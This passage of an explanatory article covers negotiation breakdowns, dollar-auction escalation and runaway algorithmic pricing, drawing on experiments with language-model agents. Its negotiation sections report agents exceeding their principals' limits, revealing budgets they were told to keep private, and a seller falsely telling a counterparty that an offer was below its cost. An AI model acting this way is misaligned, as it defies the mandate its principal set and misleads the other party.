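| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
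| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Buyers exceeded their budgets only when those budgets were below the retail price. Sellers were also more likely to sell below cost when the buyer's budget was lowest, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5% of those cases.

Generous budgets caused a different problem, overpayment. With budgets 20% above the retail price, buyers running on four of the nine models sometimes paid more than retail. Typically, the seller asked about the budget, the buyer revealed it despite being told to avoid doing so, and the seller raised its price towards that figure. Buyers with large budgets also got discounts up to nearly 9 percentage points smaller. Part of that gap may exist because a buyer with a low budget can only buy at a large discount.

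As in the theory, sellers faced a trade-off between better terms and more deals. GPT-4o-mini made the most profit per sale but sold little, while GPT-3.5 sold a lot at thin margins. GPT-4.1 balanced the two and made 13 times GPT-3.5's total profit.

All nine models are now old, but loss-making deals haven't disappeared. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues reported in *Who Should Know What?* (November 2026) that Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price worse than no deal in 13 of 180 negotiations in which it did not know the other side's limit. In one of them, a buyer with a limit of 41.4 agreed to pay 55, even though in private notes written in the same step it had calculated that it would lose 13.6 and recommended rejecting the deal. The experiment's safeguard blocked all 13 deals.

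### Demands that don't fit together

Agents can also fail to reach a deal when they know almost everything about each other's position. In *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, negotiated over road space, one for self-driving cars and the other for human drivers. In each round, both publicly claimed a share of the road, and they had a deal as soon as their claims added up to no more than the whole road. Each round of delay cut the outcome's value by 10%. After five rounds without a deal, each side received a share in proportion to its traffic. Both agents knew the rules and the traffic on each side, so the theory for informed bargainers suggests they should have settled early.

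In one trial, with both agents told to be fair, the claims started at 0.70 and 0.40, a total of 1.10. The total fell to 1.05 in the second round and 1.00 in the third, which made a deal. In another, with both told to bargain aggressively, the agent for self-driving cars gradually cut its claim from 0.85 to 0.65. Meanwhile, the agent for human drivers raised its own from 0.30 to 0.50, so the total stayed at 1.15 in all five rounds, even though the first agent's claims alone would have suggested steady progress. The fallback then gave them 78% and 22% of the road, which after the delay was worth about a third less than the same split in the first round.

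Agreement depended heavily on whether the agents were instructed to be aggressive or fair. When both agents had information about traffic safety, two aggressive agents agreed in 32% of trials and two fair ones in 99%. The rate was 55% when only the agent for human drivers was fair and 84% when only the agent for self-driving cars was. The safety information said that human drivers need more space, and the agent for human drivers used this to justify larger claims. Without the information, the fair version of that agent agreed in 70% of trials.

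Fairness had a drawback too, because two fair agents left at least a fifth of the road unclaimed in 27% of their deals. Aggressive agents rarely did, but they reached only one deal in 15 trials when the two sides had equal traffic, compared with 42 in 120 when traffic was unequal.

Across all conditions, 330 of the 1,080 trials ended without a deal. A companion paper, *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), looked for exchanges in which one agent pressed or dismissed the other and the other responded by raising its claim. This happened in every failed trial but in only 2.7% of successful ones. The contrast is less informative than it looks, because higher claims themselves make a deal impossible and trials that succeed early leave less time for a quarrel. In some successful trials, the agents kept arguing while lowering their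 claims.

### More information, fewer trades

Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models at a low reasoning setting, including several of the strongest available in late 2026. In their auctions, three copies of a model acted as buyers and three as sellers, each trading one item. All six submitted a single price at the same time. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of their prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

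In one version, each agent knew its own limit and how the others ranked. In the other, every agent knew all the exact limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply to the second version, because nothing is private, yet nine of the ten models achieved smaller gains from trade under full disclosure. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 94.6% of the possible gains to 64.1%, Grok 4.7 from 97.4% to 62.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 97% to 78%. GPT-5.1 fell less, from 98.9% to 91.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5 hardly changed.

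The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but the buyers' offers no longer met the sellers' asking prices. A seller with a limit of 60 who knows that the buyer would pay 80 may ask for 78. The buyer, who knows the seller's limit, may offer 62. Each would have accepted the other's price, but the trade fails because the offer is below the asking price. Any price between 60 and 80 would work if both named it, but they can't work out which one to name from the limits alone. The models lost mainly the most valuable trades, unlike the rational bidders in Chatterjee and Samuelson's example, who lose only the least valuable ones.

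Erdogan and colleagues also tested all six pairings of four different models. Each pairing lost between 4.9 and 14.6 percentage points, so the problem wasn't limited to identical agents making the same choice.

In one-on-one haggling, disclosing exact limits could instead help agents agree. A deal was possible in all 30 negotiations in each condition. When the agents knew only that some price would suit both, GPT-5.1 failed to agree in 30% of four-message talks, and Grok 4.7 in 20% of six-message talks. When they knew the exact limits, those rates fell to 6.7% and zero. This is probably because an agent can accept a harsh offer when the two sides take turns, whereas two harsh offers made at the same time don't produce a deal.

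The resulting deals were lopsided. With two messages, one side made an offer and the other could only accept or reject it. GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer took 97% of the gain. More messages made the split more even for most models, but not for Grok 4.7.

Exact limits also helped when the deal itself was hard to find. In swaps involving ten kinds of goods, full disclosure raised the gains for nine of the ten models. When a third copy of the model acted as a go-between, knowing both sides' exact values and proposing a swap for them to accept or reject, the results were close to the best possible. But Erdogan and colleagues gave the go-between the true values, and agents reporting their own values would have the usual reason to misstate them.

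Fixed message types may also help agents reach a deal. Albayaydh and Zhao found that two models reached a deal in about 97% and 93% of negotiations in free conversation, and in 100% under a structured protocol. With 30 trials per condition, the difference is only one failed negotiation for the first model and two for the second.

### When one party wants no deal

A group negotiation may include someone who wants it to fail. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate projects with five issues, such as budget and location. The agents took turns proposing a complete package, which needed four of five votes to pass. One agent secretly wanted no agreement. Every game had a package that met the minimum of all four honest agents, so they could have passed it without the saboteur's vote.

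In the main setting, groups running on Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed in 47% of games and groups on Grok 4.1 Fast in 41.5%. Groups on GPT-5.4 Mini agreed in 95.5% of games, but 14.7% of their agreements were invalid because an agent had accepted less than its minimum. With the model's reasoning switched off, they agreed in 99.5% of games, and the invalid share rose to 67.8%.

Sarker and colleagues then let the Gemini and Grok agents rate one another's trustworthiness after each game and carry the scores into the next. By the fifth game, the honest agents ranked the saboteur last in at least 82.5% of assessments. Yet with the scores alone, 47% to 64.5% of games ended without a deal, and no group did significantly better than it had without them.

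The agents failed to use the scores when they voted. In one final round, an agent rejected a package because it distrusted another party and expected the deal to fail "regardless of my vote". But when the saboteur votes no, a package needs every other vote to pass, so this is when an honest agent's vote matters most. Agents told to bargain hard also rejected most packages that met their own minimum, often because they thought it was too early to settle.

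In the setting with a single hard bargainer, giving Grok agents the same trust scores along with instructions on how to use trust when voting raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points. The same instructions with random scores produced no clear gain over having no scores, so the information in the scores mattered as well as the instructions. Gemini benefited much less, although it identified the saboteur at least as reliably as Grok.

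### Telling unavoidable losses from mistakes

Private minimums could have made some of the failures in Sarker and colleagues' games unavoidable, but Grok's agents reached more deals with better instructions, so their private information did not account for all the deals they had lost. In two-party bargaining, a tester can make a similar comparison by drawing the limits evenly from a known range, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's example. No procedure can then collect more than about 84% of the possible gains on average, so a much lower figure suggests a problem with the agents or the protocol.

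A single failed negotiation can involve both kinds of loss. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' transcripts, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4, and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a limit of 26.6. Each knew only its own figure and the range of possible limits, 20 to 100. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25. The seller replied that 25 was below its cost, although it had calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private notes, and asked for 34. The buyer concluded that the cost was probably above 25 and made a last offer of 26. The seller again claimed that the offer was below cost and rejected it, and the talks ended.

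Until the last message, this is roughly what theory predicts. Even the best procedure for limits spread over this range closes a deal only if the gap between them is at least 20, and here it was 4.2. Overstating a cost is also an ordinary way to seek a better price. But no messages were left when the seller made its final rejection, so it gave up a certain profit of 3.6 for nothing. A few lines of code comparing the last offer with the principal's limit would have closed this deal. The same check would have stopped the buyer that agreed to pay 55 with a limit of 41.4.

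## Why does bidding run past the value of the prize?

A bidding agent can lose money in an all-pay auction, where losers pay too, even if it checks each bid against its principal's limit. The economist Martin Shubik described the best-known case in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). An auctioneer takes bids on a dollar in five-cent steps. The highest bidder wins the dollar, and the second-highest bidder must also pay but gets nothing.

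### Bidding for a dollar

Suppose A opens with 5 cents. If nobody else bids, A gains 95. B also wants a cheap dollar and bids 10. A can now quit and lose 5, or bid 15 and gain 85 if B quits. A bids 15, B faces the same kind of choice, and the bidding continues. The table shows a few points in the bidding, in cents.

| Bid of the one behind | Bid of the one ahead | Result of quitting | Result of raising and winning | Joint result if bidding stops here |
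|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | −5 | +85 | +85 |
| 45 | 50 | −45 | +45 | +5 |
| 50 | 55 | −50 | +40 | −5 |
| 95 | 100 | −95 | −5 | −95 |
| 145 | 150 | −145 | −55 | −195 |

Once the bids reach 50 and 55, the two bidders together owe more than the dollar is worth. At 95 and 100, the one behind can no longer make a profit, but it would rather lose 5 than 95, so it bids 105. In every row, raising and winning leaves a bidder 90 better off than quitting, because it costs 10 more and brings in 100, so the incentive to raise is as strong at 150 as at 10. Bids climb steadily because the steps stay the same size, whereas automated prices can accelerate even without sunk costs.

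Shubik recommended playing the dollar auction at a party with a large crowd in high spirits. He wrote that after two bids "the paradox of escalation is real" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game*, 2011).

A bidder that decides in advance when to stop can still bid more than the prize is worth. When it reaches its planned stopping point, it must decide again, as Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) point out in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*. Stopping won't recover its earlier bids, and one more small raise might still win.

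Contests can work like this when competitors can't recover what they spend. Ødegaard and Zheng's example is the Netflix Prize, which in 2006 offered a million dollars for a film recommendation program at least 10% better than Netflix's own. Teams could see how well their rivals were doing and put in more work to overtake them, and the losers got nothing for their work.

### Passing the prize without a mistake

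Raising pays off only if the rival is likely enough to quit. Suppose A is behind at 45 and B is ahead at 50. Raising to 55 commits A to paying 10 more. If B then quits, A gets the prize of 100. If B raises to 60, A is behind again and faces the same decision.

Assume for the moment that being behind is worth nothing, apart from the money already lost. The raise is then worth

100q − 10,

which is zero when q = 0.1. If B quits with probability 0.1, A gains nothing on average from either raising or quitting, so being behind really is worth nothing. A can then also raise with probability 0.9 and quit with probability 0.1, which makes B indifferent in turn. This is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither bidder can do better by changing only its own. It is called mixed because the bidders randomise. For any prize v and step δ, Ødegaard and Zheng show that the bidder behind raises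 with probability 1 − 2δ/v.

Both bidders treat their past bids as lost, as economists recommend, and still raise nine times out of ten. Past bids matter only because they reduce the extra amount a bidder must pay to raise. A bidder who already owes 95 pays 10 more to bid 105, while a newcomer would have to pay the full 105.

After an opening bid of 5, it takes 20 raises to reach 105. If each raise has probability 0.9, the bidding exceeds the value of the prize in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of auctions, even though nobody has made an error. Most auctions stop much earlier. The winning bid averages 50, and the two bidders together pay 95 on average for a prize of 100. Ødegaard and Zheng prove that bidders do not pay more than the prize is worth on average in any equilibrium, which refutes Shubik's conjecture that rational bidders would.

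There are many other equilibria, which differ in how likely B is to answer the opening bid. With two bidders, this probability can be anything from zero to 0.95. At zero, B stays out because it expects to gain nothing on average from a fight, and A gets the dollar for 5 cents. At 0.95, the bidders together gain nothing on average. The rules don't determine which equilibrium the bidders will play. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that the escalation seen in classrooms may be a failure to coordinate on an equilibrium without a fight.

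A third bidder adds equilibria in which the lowest bidder keeps outbidding the other two until it falls too far behind, and all three gain on average.

### When both bidders know the budget

In 1986, the game theorist Barry O'Neill removed the escalation by giving both bidders the same budget and letting each know the other's. Bidders could also jump to any higher bid instead of raising by one step. Suppose the prize is 100 and each bidder can pay at most 250. The solution works backwards from the budget:

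1. Nobody can beat a bid of 250. A bidder who has bid 155 and falls behind would lose 155 by quitting, but only 150 by jumping to 250. It would therefore jump.
2. A rival that has bid 150 or less can beat 155 only by going straight to 250. That costs it at least 100 more for a prize of 100, so it has nothing to gain and quits. A bid of 155 therefore wins.
3. The same reasoning now applies with 155 in place of 250. A bidder at 60 would pay 95 more to reach 155 and win. A rival at 55 or less would have to pay at least 100 more, so it quits. A bid of 60 therefore wins too.

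The first bidder opens with 60, the second stays out, and the first gains 40. Opening lower would fail because the second bidder could then bid 60 itself.

A small change in the budget can greatly change the right opening bid. If both bidders have 195, the winning bids are 195, 100 and 5, so the right opening bid is 5. If both have 190, the right opening bid is 95. A bidder who is slightly wrong about the budget could open with far too little or far too much.

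An agent's budget is the spending limit in its mandate, which principals usually keep secret. A secret limit still caps the loss, but the other side can't use it to work out that fighting is pointless. Ødegaard and Zheng note that Demange's later work on the dollar auction kept the shared budget but gave bidders different information, and moderate escalation returned.

### Could endless bidding be rational?

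Without a budget, there is no last bid to reason back from. In *On the Rationality of Escalation*, Lescanne and Perrinel (2010) argue that endless bidding can then be rational. They start with a pattern in which A always raises and B always quits. B gains nothing by raising, since A would only raise again, while A should raise because B is about to quit. This is true at every price, so the pattern is an equilibrium. The pattern with the roles reversed is also an equilibrium.

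However, both agents always quitting is not an equilibrium, because either could then win the prize with one small bid. Lescanne and Perrinel had expected it to be one, but changed their minds when they couldn't prove it in Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs.

The escalation comes from combining the two equilibria. At any point, A can raise because it believes B will always quit from now on, and B can raise because it believes the same about A. Each follows a different equilibrium, and if neither changes its belief, the bidding never ends. Lescanne and Perrinel think this also explains why people escalate in experiments, since nobody has told them about a limit and they treat the game as if it had none.

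Abramsky and Winschel (2012), in *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting*, object that the bidders would soon notice something was wrong. They prove that, if neither bidder randomises, the only equilibria are the two in which one side always raises and the other always quits. Once both have raised, each knows they are in neither equilibrium. To carry on, A must keep believing that B is about to quit, however many times B has raised. Abramsky and Winschel conclude that explaining escalation requires a model of what the bidders believe.

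The mixed equilibrium avoids this objection, because both bidders expect the other to raise most of the time. But it doesn't support endless bidding, since each turn has a 10% chance of being the last, and the probability of 100 raises in a row is about one in 38,000. Endless bidding therefore requires bidders who don't learn from what they see. People rarely keep bidding that long, but a program with the fixed rule "raise once more, because the other side will give in" would continue unless something outside it intervened.

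In *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games* (2011), Lescanne suggests three ways to stop escalation: a referee who can declare the game over, communication between the players, and a new challenge that draws them away from the contest. Some evidence supports communication, though it comes from a conflict game rather than an auction. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), letting language models communicate reduced the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 42.5%.

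### People against people and machines

In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) ran a large experiment with a version of the dollar auction at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They recruited 1,395 people in the UK, who played in 1,033 pairs, 362 of two people and 671 of a person and a machine. Each pair played 30 rounds for a prize of 100 points, bidding in steps of 5, and both sides always paid their final bids. Either side could raise at any moment, even while ahead. A round ended when the side behind conceded or did nothing for ten seconds.

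The median pair had an average closing price of 50 points, half the value of the prize. But 14.2% of pairs averaged more than 100 over their 30 rounds, and 3.8% averaged 200 or more. The mixed equilibrium predicts much less escalation. Bidders who randomise as described above would bid past the value of the prize in 12% of auctions, but their average price over 30 rounds would stay close to 50, and fewer than one pair in 10,000 would average more than 100.

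The payment scheme may have contributed to the overbidding. Participants earned a bonus if they finished with a positive balance, but a negative balance cost them nothing. A player far behind could therefore keep gambling at no further cost. Experience seems to have reduced overbidding, since prices fell over the 30 rounds in every group.

Ferraz and Houf also varied what they told people about their opponents. They never lied, but they told some participants only that they faced "an opponent". When these participants faced another person, the median price was 56.2. Saying that the opponent was or might be human raised the median by 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 12.3). Saying that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered the median by 8.8 points (1.8 to 15.8). Calling the opponent "an AI" or describing it as an AI trained to imitate humans had no detectable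 effect.

The label had an effect even though many people didn't believe it. After the last round, 61% of those who had been told for certain that they were playing a human guessed that they had played an AI. Ferraz and Houf assigned the labels by session, so other differences between sessions could explain part of the effect.

The labels mainly changed how often people raised while they were already ahead. Such raises were common and made up just over half of what the typical participant added to the price. They aren't part of the trap Shubik described, because a leader who raises again only increases their own bill. Shubik's trap mattered more when bids were near the value of the prize, which bidders passed mainly by outbidding each other.

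The machines were small neural networks, not language models. Ferraz and Houf trained them on about 104,000 decisions by 206 pairs of people. One learned to imitate typical play, and the other gave more weight to decisions that had worked out well. Facing either machine lowered the median price by 9.3 points. But both sides made a profit in only 5.1% of pairs with a machine, compared with 14.9% of human pairs.

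The difference between human pairs and pairs with a machine probably comes from cooperation. Some human pairs reached an unspoken truce in which they took turns winning at low prices, but pairs with a machine seldom did. The machines had few examples to learn this from, because both players made a profit in only 28 of the 206 training pairs. The machines also never conceded when just one step behind, so a person could beat them only by raising while ahead. Machines designed to cooperate might do much better.

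### Do language models escalate?

Hardly anyone has tested language models in auctions of this kind. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed 15 studies that compared language models with people in strategic games and found no published comparison for all-pay auctions. No one seems to have published a dollar auction between the leading models of 2026 either.

The closest test is small and old, from a hackathon in October 2023. In *Exploring multi-agent interactions in the dollar auction*, Broadley and Huang had two agents running on GPT-3.5 bid for a dollar in 50 games. The prompt told each agent that its main goal was to win and that it could collaborate, collude or deceive. Twenty games never finished, mostly because of livelock, in which the agents kept discussing the game without bidding, even after 30 messages. In the other 30 games, the bids rarely went above a dollar.

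Broadley and Huang read 11 of the conversations closely. In six, the agents tried to arrange a split of the winnings, and they succeeded in two. A split is the best result available to the bidders, since one can buy the dollar for 5 cents and share the other 95.

Staying below a dollar didn't necessarily mean that the model understood the game. In an earlier trial, one of the researchers played against ChatGPT by hand. ChatGPT raised its bids to a dollar, stopped, and lost the dollar. When asked to play again, it did the same thing. Stopping at the face value limited the loss, but a bidder that plans to stop there would do better not to bid at all against a rival who won't give in.

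Language models have also played the war of attrition, a game similar to the dollar auction. Both sides' losses grow for as long as they hold out, and the last to quit wins. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), agents tended to end the game early, even without extra training. They held out longer in a version where the conditions changed during play.

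### Throwing good money after bad

There is more evidence on a related human weakness, escalation of commitment, or putting more into a failing project because of what one has already put in. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted a classic psychology experiment for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model played a financial executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company.

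In the first study, either the model or a predecessor gave $10 million to one of two divisions. The model then received five years of results and divided another $20 million between them. People in the original experiment put the most into a failing division they had chosen themselves, but the model put the least into one it had chosen. It gave that division $4.65 million on average, compared with $5.18 million for a failing division chosen by a predecessor. Successful divisions received about $14 million in both cases.

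In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. When the vice-president proposed putting more money into a failing division, the model did not support the plan in any of 500 trials.

In the third study, two agents exchanged three rounds of messages before the decision. When one agent decided and the other only advised, Barkett and colleagues counted 46.2% of 249 trials as escalation. When the two decided together as peers, the rate was 99.2% of 251 trials. This suggests that agents who have to agree can talk each other into a bad investment that one of them would have avoided alone.

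However, the figures behind this result are inconsistent. Barkett and colleagues report that the average share of the money that went to the consumer division was 0.462 with an adviser, 0.992 with peers and 0.487 overall, but the two groups were almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73. The first two figures are also the same as the escalation rates, which suggests a mistake in the table. It is therefore unclear how much money the agents put into the failing division. The first study reported amounts rather than an escalation rate, so it doesn't provide a direct baseline either.

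In the fourth study, the model played a vice-president who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years. The character had stock options that depended on the division, was at risk of losing the job, and was going through a divorce while paying for a child's college education. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average, and at least 60% in more than 97% of 2,000 trials. The study shows that a prompt can make the model favour a losing project, but it doesn't isolate the effect of past spending, because the stock options alone gave the character a selfish reason to fund the division.

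A newer experiment, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), tested the effect of past spending more directly. It looked for a sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, under different scenarios, labels and personas. The effect was zero in nine of twelve conditions and below two percentage points in the others.

This is reassuring about failing projects, but much less so about all-pay auctions. Bidders in the mixed equilibrium ignore their past bids, yet they still bid past the value of the prize in 12% of auctions. A model without a sunk-cost bias could do the same, because it weighs the low cost of the next raise against the chance that its rival quits. Testing a model for sunk-cost bias therefore can't replace testing two agents in the auction itself.

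### Language models in ordinary auctions

Researchers have studied language models much more often in auctions where losers pay nothing. In second-price auctions, people often mistakenly bid above their true value, as about 40% did in one experiment. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested whether five models make the same mistake. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly bid below their value, and GPT-5-mini bid its value. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku overbid, as people often do. Bidding too low can make a principal miss a good purchase, but it doesn't lead to overpayment.

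The models also timed their bids differently depending on how the auction ended. In an eBay-style market with a fixed closing time, 63% of the decisive bids came in the last period. When a rule extended the closing time, only 7% did. People on eBay and in Amazon's early auctions responded to closing rules the same way. A last-minute bid leaves rivals no time to answer, so a fixed closing time can cut a bidding war short, while an extension lets it continue.

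Most of those five models are now old. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tested eleven newer ones as merchants competing for customers against three specialised programs. Their profits correlated slightly more with how much they earned per sale (0.99) than with how often they won a customer (0.88). Claude Opus 4.6 made $2,976 with very high reasoning effort, while GPT-5.4 made $266 with none. A simple learning algorithm made $1,426, beating six of the eleven models at their basic settings. Some models evidently priced badly, but these auctions had no sunk bids, so the results are weak evidence of how the same models would behave in a dollar auction.

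Language models sometimes pay more than a prize is worth when nobody knows its exact value. Suppose a crate of returned goods has a resale value of 100, and five agents estimate it at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. If each bids 10 less than its estimate and the winner pays its own bid, the agent with the highest estimate wins at 110 and loses 10. This is called the winner's curse, and it happens because the highest bidder is usually the one who overestimated the value the most. To avoid it, each agent has to bid low enough to allow for the fact that, if it wins, its estimate was probably too high.

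Like people, all five models that Shah and colleagues tested suffered more from the winner's curse when the winner paid its own bid than when it paid the second-highest bid. In *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, agents running on ChatGPT and DeepSeek bid below their estimates, but not by enough when the estimates were high. Showing them the results of earlier auctions reduced the problem.

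## How do automated prices drive each other up or down without limit?

In the dollar auction, every raise is the same size. When sellers set prices as a percentage of each other's, the changes themselves can grow. Suppose seller A always charges *a* times seller B's price, and B always charges *b* times A's. If B starts at *p*, A moves to *ap* and B then moves to *abp*. Each full round multiplies both prices by the loop gain *ab*, so after *n* rounds B's price is

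p × (ab)ⁿ.

If *ab* is above 1, prices grow without limit. If it is below 1, they shrink towards zero or stop at a floor, such as a minimum price in one seller's program. A loop gain below 1 was harmless in the bicycle negotiation because it applied to the size of each move, so the moves died out, whereas here it applies to the price itself.

Prices can settle if one seller's rule includes an anchor, an amount that doesn't depend on the rival's price. Suppose A matches B's price, and B charges half of A's price plus 20. From a start of 100, B's price goes to 70, 55 and 47.5, and it approaches 40 wherever it starts. Such an anchor makes prices settle only if the loop gain, here 0.5, is below 1.

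### The book that cost $23 million

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a colleague in Eisen's biology lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print academic book. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the rules behind the new copies' prices.

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. The loop gain was 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. By the end of the second day, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. After eight more rounds, its price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April 2011.

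On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed the high price. The other program then lowered its price to $134.97, still 1.270589 times profnath's. From there, the same two rules would have brought prices back to the peak in about 51 days.

Eisen could only guess at the sellers' motives. He thought profnath probably wanted to offer the cheapest new copy by a tiny margin. He suspected that bordeebook didn't own the book and would have to buy a copy elsewhere if someone ordered it, with the markup covering the cost. Bordeebook had far more customer ratings than most sellers, so it could hope that some buyers would pay extra.

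Either rule would have been harmless against a person who kept the book at $50. profnath would have charged $49.92, or bordeebook $63.53, and the price would have stayed there. Even a person who adjusted the price now and then would almost certainly not have followed a rival into the millions. A maximum price in either program would also have stopped the rise, but neither seems to have had one.

### Racing to the bottom

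Two sellers that each undercut the other by 1% have a loop gain of 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, which halves their prices every 35 rounds, or about every day and a half if they reprice hourly. A fixed rule can include a minimum price, but a language model that improvises its prices may sell below cost.

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) had five copies of a model run competing firms for 365 simulated days. Goods cost 1 per unit, and each firm started with 500 in cash and paid 2 a day in overheads. Each customer compared three randomly chosen firms and bought from the cheapest. Of the firms, 87% went bankrupt with Gemini 3 Flash and 67% with GPT 5.4. Firms undercut one another until they were selling at a loss, and after most had failed, the survivors charged more than three times the unit cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firm went bankrupt and prices settled at 1.94 times cost. Each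 rate comes from only three runs, but the difference between 0 and 13 bankruptcies among 15 firms is large.

More firms failed when customers could compare more prices. When customers could see all five firms' prices, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even when Karten and colleagues instructed every firm to keep its prices above cost. If the firms obeyed, selling below cost can't explain those failures. A more likely cause is that customers who see every price all buy from the cheapest firm, and a firm with no sales spends its 500 on overheads within 250 days.

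Agents that sell can also settle on high prices together, but that is price-fixing rather than a runaway loop.

### When all the buyers switch at once

Customers' agents can also help create a price loop. Reid and colleagues describe a market such as energy or insurance, where a few sellers offer much the same service and many customers let an agent choose the seller. A small price cut by one seller may attract a large share of the agents at once. If the seller responds by raising its price, the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, which then raises its price too.

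Suppose three sellers each charge 100 and each have 300 customers, and one cuts its price by 1%. Few people would bother to switch, so the seller might gain 6 customers, an increase of 2%. If it raises its price by 0.1% for every 1% of extra demand, the price goes up by 0.2%, and the loop gain is 0.2. If the customers used agents that always chose the cheapest seller, all 600 of the other sellers' customers would switch. Demand would rise by 200% and the price by 20%, so the loop gain would be 20. Because a cut leads to a rise, the price swings back and forth instead of moving steadily in one direction. The swings are also limited, because demand can't rise any further once every customer has switched.

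Reid and colleagues' example is hypothetical, but Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a similar case in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*. Fifty language-model agents each had one load a day to ship for thirty days and ranked three of twenty trucking firms. Each firm had a fixed daily capacity and raised its price when requests exceeded it. In one run with GPT-5.4 mini, 37 of the 50 agents ranked the same firm first on the first day. That firm's price reached the simulation's cap within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%.

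The agents then spread out among the firms instead of all moving to the next one, and about 90% of loads still got a truck. But the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight, and the customers' gains from trade halved. When a simple formula ranked the firms identically for every customer, only 23% of loads got a truck. The language-model agents probably did better because Ezaki and colleagues had given them different priorities, such as cost or reliability.

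Mixing models from three companies had no clear effect, since all three companies' models favoured the same firm on the first day. Showing the agents how much capacity each firm had left cut the share of choices going to the top three firms by about a third and doubled the customers' gains.

### Corrections that arrive too late

Feedback that should stabilise a price can destabilise it if it arrives late. Suppose a price is 10 too high and an agent corrects the whole error it sees. With current figures, one cut of 10 fixes the price. If the figures are one round old, the agent still sees the old error after its first cut, so it cuts by 10 again and the price ends up 10 too low. Because of the same delay, it later raises the price by 10 twice, and the cycle repeats forever. If the agent corrected only half the error it sees, the price would settle despite the delay, but if it corrected more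 than the whole error, the swings would keep growing.

In *Intelligence is in the Interaction*, Chopra (2026) of the MIT Media Lab had six identical agents fish the same simulated sea for 35 rounds. Each tried to maximise its own catch and shared its decisions and reasoning with its neighbours. The stock regrew slowly, so the damage from overfishing became clear only later. Within a few rounds, the agents cut the stock from about 2,500 to under 200. Most eventually fished less, but at different times. Whenever the stock began to recover, some agent increased its catch and pushed the stock down again, and it remained stuck at 29.

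Chopra also tested a protocol he had helped develop, in which agents tell each other how their decisions would change if conditions changed. The stock crashed just as hard at first, but the agents then cut back at about the same time, and the stock recovered to 701. They also caught more fish overall, 4,480 compared with 3,454. Chopra gives a single figure for each version, so it is unclear how much the results vary between runs. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of delay, because each agent gains from taking more fish even when it knows exactly how many are left.

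The Beer Game, a classic supply-chain exercise, is closer to a pure case of delay. A retailer, a distributor, a supplier and a factory each see only their own stock and their neighbour's orders, and deliveries take time. Each orders a little extra to be safe, and the next one up the chain treats the extra as real demand. According to Chopra, a 10% rise in customer demand can become a 200% jump in production. The percentage increase grows 20-fold over four stages, or slightly more than doubles at each. Language-model agents produced the same kind of swings as human players.

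### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC.

The trigger was a mutual fund company's sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, which began at 2:32 p.m. These contracts are futures on the S&P 500 share index, and the 75,000 were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and it finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of the same size, the company had sold partly by hand and partly with programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

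Other programs amplified the selling. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began selling them on. This added to the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In a simplified version of this loop, each contract the program sells leads to *v* contracts of trading in the next minute, and the program responds by selling another 0.09*v*. The loop gain is above 1 if *v* is more than about 11. Volume had also become a poor guide to the number of real buyers. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45 p.m., high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

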